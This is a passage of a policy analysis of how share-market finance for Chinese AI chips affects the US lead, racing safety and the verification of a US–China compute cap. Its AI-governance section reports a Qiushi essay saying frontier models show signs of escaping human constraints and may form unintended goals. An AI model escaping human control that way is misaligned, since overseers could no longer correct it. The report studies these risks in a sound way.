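| Assumption changed | Chinese compute (1 = no extra finance) | US lead | Time China gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.15 | 8.7 times | 6.6 weeks |
| Domestic chips are a quarter of Chinese compute | 1.075 | 9.3 times | 3.4 weeks |
| Domestic output grows 30% faster for three years | 1.60 | 6.3 times | 22 weeks |
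| New tools raise domestic output fivefold | 3.00 | 3.3 times | 52 weeks |
| US compute grows 1.5 times a year | 1.15 | 8.7 times | 18 weeks |

Three years of faster growth would matter more than three times as much as one year. But few Chinese booms have lasted that long, and sustaining the growth would require share markets to stay open for most of the period and factories to keep finding machines to buy.

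The fivefold case matches the target that Nikkei reported for China's advanced wafers. It would need far more memory than CXMT plans to make soon, or chip designs that use less of it. A breakthrough in tools would make finance much more valuable, because factories could spend freely on machines that work, but most of the year gained would still be due to the toolmakers.

A slump in American investment seems more plausible than it did a year ago. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that the capital spending of five American technology companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep building at that pace. Epoch AI adds that AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up further would require dramatic economic changes. In a slump, the same 15% gain in Chinese compute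 would equal 18 weeks of American compute growth instead of six or seven. But the ratio of American to Chinese compute would be no different, and American labs would make less progress in each of those weeks. The slump helps China more if Chinese compute keeps growing at its old pace, because the ratio then falls every month.

Two of these conditions together can outweigh everything else in the table. If domestic output grew 30% faster for three years while American compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, China would gain more than a year.

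Pooling China's compute in a single national effort would have a larger effect than any of the cases in the table. The AI Futures Project estimated that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's compute in 2025, and that a national effort could have 10%. At the example's growth rate, a tenfold increase takes about 25 months. The project's scenario had Beijing start pooling in 2026, but there has been little public sign of it. Financing through share sales probably makes pooling harder, because investors have bought shares in separate companies and would object to those companies handing over their chips. To predict how strong China's best model will be, forecasters should therefore track who gets the accelerators as closely as how many there are.

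### Booms and sudden stops

Market funding widens the range of possible outcomes more than it shifts the average. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a boom raises domestic chip output by 30%, a 25% chance that a closed market cuts it by 20%, and a 50% chance of no change. Under the example's other assumptions, China gains 6.6 weeks in the boom and loses five if the market closes. The average effect is less than half a week, but the two extremes are nearly 12 weeks apart. A forecast that leaves out finance will therefore be too confident, and one that includes only the boom will be too optimistic about China.

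A market slide can also cut off a company's funding partway through building a factory. The STAR 50 lost nearly all of its spring gains in under four months, while factories take years to build. *China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value* reports that Shenzhen's ChiNext index fell 36% in the same slide, so companies could not escape by listing on another mainland board.

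Some predictions made at the height of the boom can now be tested against the collapse. In June, five days before the STAR 50 peaked, Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that Chinese chipmakers would probably take a much larger share of domestic AI servers. Cambricon's sales have kept growing since, even as its shares fell. Predictions about fundraising have done much worse, as YMTC's stalled listing shows. The October lows should therefore hardly change forecasts of chip output for 2027, but they probably should change forecasts of how many model developers will still be training large models in 2028.

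State money and the big platforms' income limit the damage from a fall in share prices, but they can't protect China from every shock. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain, such as a crisis over Taiwan. A forecast of the race to 2030 should give these disruptions more weight than another fall in share prices.

### What to watch

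The indicators that could change these estimates fastest are mostly in factories and company accounts:

- CXMT's output of high-bandwidth memory. Reaching the 55,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis expects for 2027 by the middle of that year would be a good reason to raise forecasts for 2028. If CXMT still has no volume production by then, even Epoch AI's numbers are too high.
- Huawei's delivery dates. Besides the Ascend 960DT, due early in 2027, its rotating chairman, David Wang, promised the 960PR for that year's third quarter, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Shipments matter more than launches, since Huawei could announce a chip on time and have memory for only a few thousand.
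- Prepayments from chip designers to foundries and memory makers. These appear in the accounts of listed companies and show investors' money reserving future production. Rising prepayments without rising shipments would suggest that designers are only bidding up the price of the same wafers.
- Follow-on share sales. The size of the discount says more about access to money than the index does. Several large sales at discounts near 10% would mean the market had reopened for companies that need it, while a long gap would put MetaX and MiniMax under pressure first.
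- Orders for bonding machines. Besi, the Dutch supplier, took a record €250 million of orders in the last quarter of 2025, and its orders for hybrid bonding machines more than doubled again in early 2026. Epoch AI calls this a noisy signal, because Besi's customers are all over the world.
- The share of domestic accelerators in new data centres, along with where their processors and memory came from.

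Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, told TIME that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have". Some of the figures above will stay hidden, and Chinese companies have good reasons to conceal their suppliers.

The performance of Chinese models will provide a more direct test. Sentinel, a forecasting group, gives a 73% chance that by March 2027 a Chinese model will score at least 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Sentinel uses that score to represent the level of Claude Fable, whose first version Anthropic announced in June 2026. A Chinese model that reached it by March would be at most nine months behind. If none reaches it by the end of 2027, despite DeepSeek's 150 billion yuan, the chip shortage is probably hurting Chinese developers more than their recent models suggest.

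## Does this financing make a US–China agreement easier or harder?

If Chinese models stay only months behind American ones, neither government can restrain the most powerful AI systems alone, because the other country's companies would carry on. China's way of financing chips and models has little bearing on a modest agreement in which the two governments talk, warn each other of accidents and promise to keep people in charge of weapons. But it probably makes a verified cap on the computing power used to train a model harder to achieve, mostly in the 2030s.

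### What the two governments were discussing in late 2026

The US–China talks in autumn 2026 concerned a modest form of agreement. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Days later, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and to open a channel for reporting incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026).

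Much about the channel was still undecided. 玉渊谭天, an account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, listed what the November round might settle in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The governments first needed to agree on what counts as a major risk. They also had to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what would happen if one side failed to report one. Bessent said before the round that it would also cover methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

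Xi and President Trump agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). In September both had rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow AI development, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). Neither was publicly asking for a limit on training.

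Chinese official writing on the dangers of AI has become much blunter. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop unintended goals during an "intelligence explosion" and could even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also blames repeated unilateral export controls for destroying the trust that joint risk assessment needs.

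The remedies in *Qiushi* are much milder than its warning. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a follow-up on the journal's website, calls for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response to keep AI under human control, but not for a cap on compute or foreign inspections. It recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and defends each country's right to choose how it regulates AI. China's planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up its own AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of a system's life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026).

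### Does a Chinese chip industry weaken Washington's hand?

Washington could in principle offer chips in exchange for restraint, and each accelerator China makes for itself reduces the value of that offer. Bessent partly supported this argument when he told CNBC, after the Shenzhen meeting, that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was building its own supply. But he added that the Chinese were "probably many years behind".

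Both of his remarks fit the evidence. Beijing has turned away most H200s, so Washington would win few concessions by licensing more of them. But Huawei's 2026 output is below 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, and DeepSeek could not buy all the compute it wanted, so an offer of Nvidia's best chips would still be valuable. Money from the share boom will probably not change that before about 2030. Washington kept export controls out of the September talks, so it was not using this bargaining power to obtain safety commitments.

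A stronger China might even be more willing to sign an agreement. A cap on each country's total compute, agreed while the United States had about eight times as much, would fix China in second place. Beijing has good reason to refuse such a cap, but less reason as the gap closes. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on limiting strategic weapons in 1969, when the Soviet arsenal of long-range missiles was catching up with the American one. A cap on the size of any single training run, however, would restrict American companies first, because they can afford the largest runs, so Beijing has more reason to accept one while it is behind.

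### A simple model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

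A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the team hates to lose.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which makes winning worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e, and the leader can be exactly that careful without losing:

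leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity (at most 1)

With a lead of 0.6 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster. In the earlier example of easier finance for Chinese chips, a six-month lag in AI models shrank by about eleven days, or 6%. If the lead here also shrinks by 6%, the leader's safety level falls to about 0.7 and the chance of disaster rises to about 30%. Capability in the model isn't measured in months, so these figures show only the direction and rough scale of the effect. If the lead is larger than the enmity, the leader takes every precaution, and a slightly smaller lead doesn't affect safety.

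Capital markets can also change the number of teams in the race. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and some maximum, the average gap between the best two of n teams is the maximum divided by n + 1, so going from three teams to five shrinks the gap by a third. Share sales have probably kept Zhipu and MiniMax in the race. But an extra team makes the leader less careful only if it gets close to the front, and DeepSeek, China's best-known lab, raised its money privately.

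Finance has probably had less effect on enmity. A country loses a little less from a rival's win if its investors own part of the rival's companies, and American funds once held large stakes in Chinese start-ups. But most of those funds had left before 2025, and the Treasury's proposed ban on private investment in Chinese AI would keep them out.

In the model, knowing more about capability can make the race less safe. If two teams know neither their own capability nor the other's, each chooses a safety level of M/(2e), where M is the maximum capability. If they know both, the winner's safety averages M/(3e), a third lower (as long as M is no larger than e), because teams that know they are almost level reduce safety to get ahead. So a prospectus that reveals how close a Chinese developer is to the frontier could make the race more dangerous, even though one that reveals chip sales could help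 inspectors.

Share prices may also distort what each side believes. A company about to sell shares benefits from appearing to catch up, and Shanghai's listing guideline for model developers counts benchmark rankings as evidence. In the model, a leader who wrongly thinks the lead has shrunk takes too few precautions. Bessent already argues that American labs must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. But American labs can test most Chinese models directly, which should correct much of the exaggeration, though claims about chips are harder to check.

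### Investors who would lose from a limit

A cap on AI would cost many Chinese shareholders money, because AI companies make up a large part of the stock market's value. Banks that have promised to finance the industry and cities that own stakes in chip companies could lose money too.

Who would lose from a cap depends on its form. A limit on training would hurt Zhipu and MiniMax, which depend on releasing new models, but chip companies could keep selling accelerators for running existing ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes limits on chip production as one way to enforce a pause. Those limits would hurt CXMT, its suppliers and the government of Hefei, all of which have better access to Beijing than the small investors do.

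One recent case suggests that commercial interests can soften Chinese AI policy. In July 2026, officials discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, but the draft export rules of October left most of that access in place. Beijing also wants Chinese models to spread abroad for its own reasons, so investors may have had no influence on the rules.

Beijing has been willing to impose much larger losses. In November 2020 the Shanghai exchange suspended what would have been the world's largest share sale, by Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. The campaign against internet companies that followed greatly reduced their market value. But a falling market worries the authorities, who supported share prices in the autumn of 2026 and reportedly held back new listings. Beijing would probably sign a limit it thought necessary for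 security, but would try hard to avoid one that looked likely to cause a crash.

American investors have even more at stake than Chinese investors, because American companies are spending several times as much. Shareholder resistance is a reason to expect fewer limits in both countries.

### What listed companies reveal and conceal

Listing makes useful facts public, such as how much of Zhipu's research budget goes to computing services, how many accelerators Enflame has shipped and how much unsold inventory Hygon holds. A foreign government could use such figures to check China's declarations under a treaty, because a company that secretly diverted chips would also have to hide the missing revenue from its auditors.

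Disclosure rules give companies wide latitude to withhold the facts that a treaty inspector would most want. A CSRC regulation in force since July 2025 allows listed companies to withhold information that involves state or commercial secrets, and to replace names with code names or summaries. In its annual report for 2024, Cambricon disclosed that one customer provided about 79% of its revenue, without naming the customer. Pre-review in Shanghai and confidential filing in Hong Kong also temporarily keep some listing applications private.

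Chip designers also have good reason to hide their suppliers from American officials. If the two governments wanted company disclosures to support an agreement, the United States would probably have to promise not to use them for sanctions.

Even honest prospectuses would cover too few chips to verify an agreement, because Huawei, China's leading accelerator designer, has no listed shares, and neither do ByteDance and DeepSeek, two of the largest users. Company accounts also record chip sales but not where the chips are. An inspector who knows that Tencent bought 30,000 of Enflame's chips still has to find out which buildings they are in and what they are being used for.

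### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the fullest public account of how to check compliance with a limit on AI training. Inspectors would first locate the chips, then rule out the data centres that could not support a large training run, and finally check that the remaining ones are not carrying one out.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for hidden data centres, because only a few factories make the chips and developers can split a training run between many buildings. Inspectors could visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave, which needs no new technology. Alternatively, servers around the world could check a chip's location by sending it signals and timing its replies, since the delay limits how far away it can be. The chip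 would need a secret key that nobody could extract, or its owner could fake the replies.

Each known data centre would keep a register of all its computing jobs. Inspectors would re-run a sample of them on machines both governments trusted, then calculate whether the unexplained chip-hours were enough for an illegal training run. Another method would restrict the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send answers to users but too slow for large-scale training.

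The count of chips would have to be nearly complete to enforce a limit on training runs. Suppose the treaty bans runs above 10^26 calculations. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 calculations a second at its peak and might average 40% of that in training. A secret 100-day run just over the limit would then need about 29,000 H100s, or Chinese chips of equal total power. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to equal 880,000 H100s, so hiding about one in thirty of that year's chips would be enough.

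Chips would be easy to hide at the factory. Outsiders disagree widely about SMIC's yield, so they would struggle to spot a false figure. If the true yield were 45% and SMIC reported 40%, one working chip in nine would go unrecorded. Inspectors inside the plant could examine the rejected chips and compare the number of processors with the number of high-bandwidth memory stacks that CXMT delivered. But that comparison would miss about half of Huawei's 2026 accelerators, which don't use that memory.

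A domestic chip industry complicates an agreement most by making it harder to verify. The United States can learn a lot about Nvidia's chips without China's help, from the company's sales records and from the overseas data centres that must now identify their users. It could also require location checks in chips before they leave the factory. Only China can supply the equivalent records for a Huawei chip that SMIC made. Washington would need inspectors in Chinese factories, and the defence of national choice on *Qiushi*'s website suggests Beijing would resist.

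The US already tracks China's chips poorly, however. The gap between the low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled Nvidia chips is about 45 times what the secret run needs, and those chips are unrelated to Chinese finance. SMIC makes nearly all of China's advanced processors and CXMT most of its advanced memory, so inspectors at a handful of factories could count Chinese-made chips better than anyone now counts smuggled ones. Inspectors would have more sites to watch as investors fund new foundries and memory makers.

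The better tools may also arrive too late. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware methods and finds that the ones a treaty would need most, such as on-chip meters that count calculations, are the least developed. Ansari cites one estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread widely. If work began at the end of 2026, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Factories that the 2026 boom paid for could reach volume production between 2029 and 2031, so they might make chips without meters for several years.

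Scher and Thiergart still think verification is likely to be feasible, even soon, because physical access can replace much of the missing technology. They assume strong political support on both sides. As China's chip industry grows, Beijing would have to grant more access, so a treaty would need more political support.

### Beijing's brake

The Chinese state could enforce a limit on its own companies faster than most governments could. It can hold back stock market listings, as it did in 2023 and reportedly again in the autumn of 2026. It can also block a chatbot's public release, refuse to approve a large data centre, or influence companies such as CXMT and YMTC through its stakes in them.

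Control over listings is the weakest of these tools for slowing AI. It stops new fundraising, but Zhipu could keep training for a long time on what it has already raised. Huawei and ByteDance don't need the stock market. DeepSeek's state shareholders have no votes. An order to a data centre operator would work within days, and the government could give one even if the operator had never sold shares.

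State control also doesn't help Washington trust an agreement. American officials could not easily tell whether Beijing had stopped a training run or had told the company to continue quietly, so verification would still depend on counting chips. Beijing has also spent the past decade using its control over finance to speed up the industry.

### Would a crash cool the race?

The autumn of 2026 gives little support to the idea that a financial collapse would reduce the appetite for racing by leaving companies unable to raise money for more compute. It was only a partial test, but while share prices fell, DeepSeek raised twice as much as it had in June, with more of the money coming from the state, and Huawei brought forward its next chip. The dialogue with Washington began in the same months, but nothing suggests that falling share prices caused it.

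A crash that hit only China would also lengthen the American lead. In the racing model, a longer lead makes the leader more careful, but it would also give American negotiators less reason to offer anything. A crash in both countries would probably slow them more evenly, and might make a cap easier to accept because companies would already be building less.

### The view that leaders decide

Many observers of the talks would say that capital markets matter little compared with what the two presidents want, and the events of November support them. Washington tightened its chip controls again on 16 November, but the Shenzhen meeting still went ahead three days later. The statement about human control of weapons had nothing to do with Moore Threads' share price. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi the two countries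 would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge."

Analysts in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from three summits in a year while Xi had strengthened his position. If they are right, the terms of any AI agreement will depend heavily on how much each leader wants one and whether he can make his government carry it out. Scher and Thiergart's conclusion about verification also depends on political will.

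Finance slowly changes the options leaders can choose from, though. Trump's term ends in January 2029, before new factories funded in the 2026 boom are likely to reach volume production. He and Xi could negotiate a cap while China still depends heavily on foreign chips and parts and has one main foundry for inspectors to watch. His successor will probably face a China that makes more of its own chips in more places.
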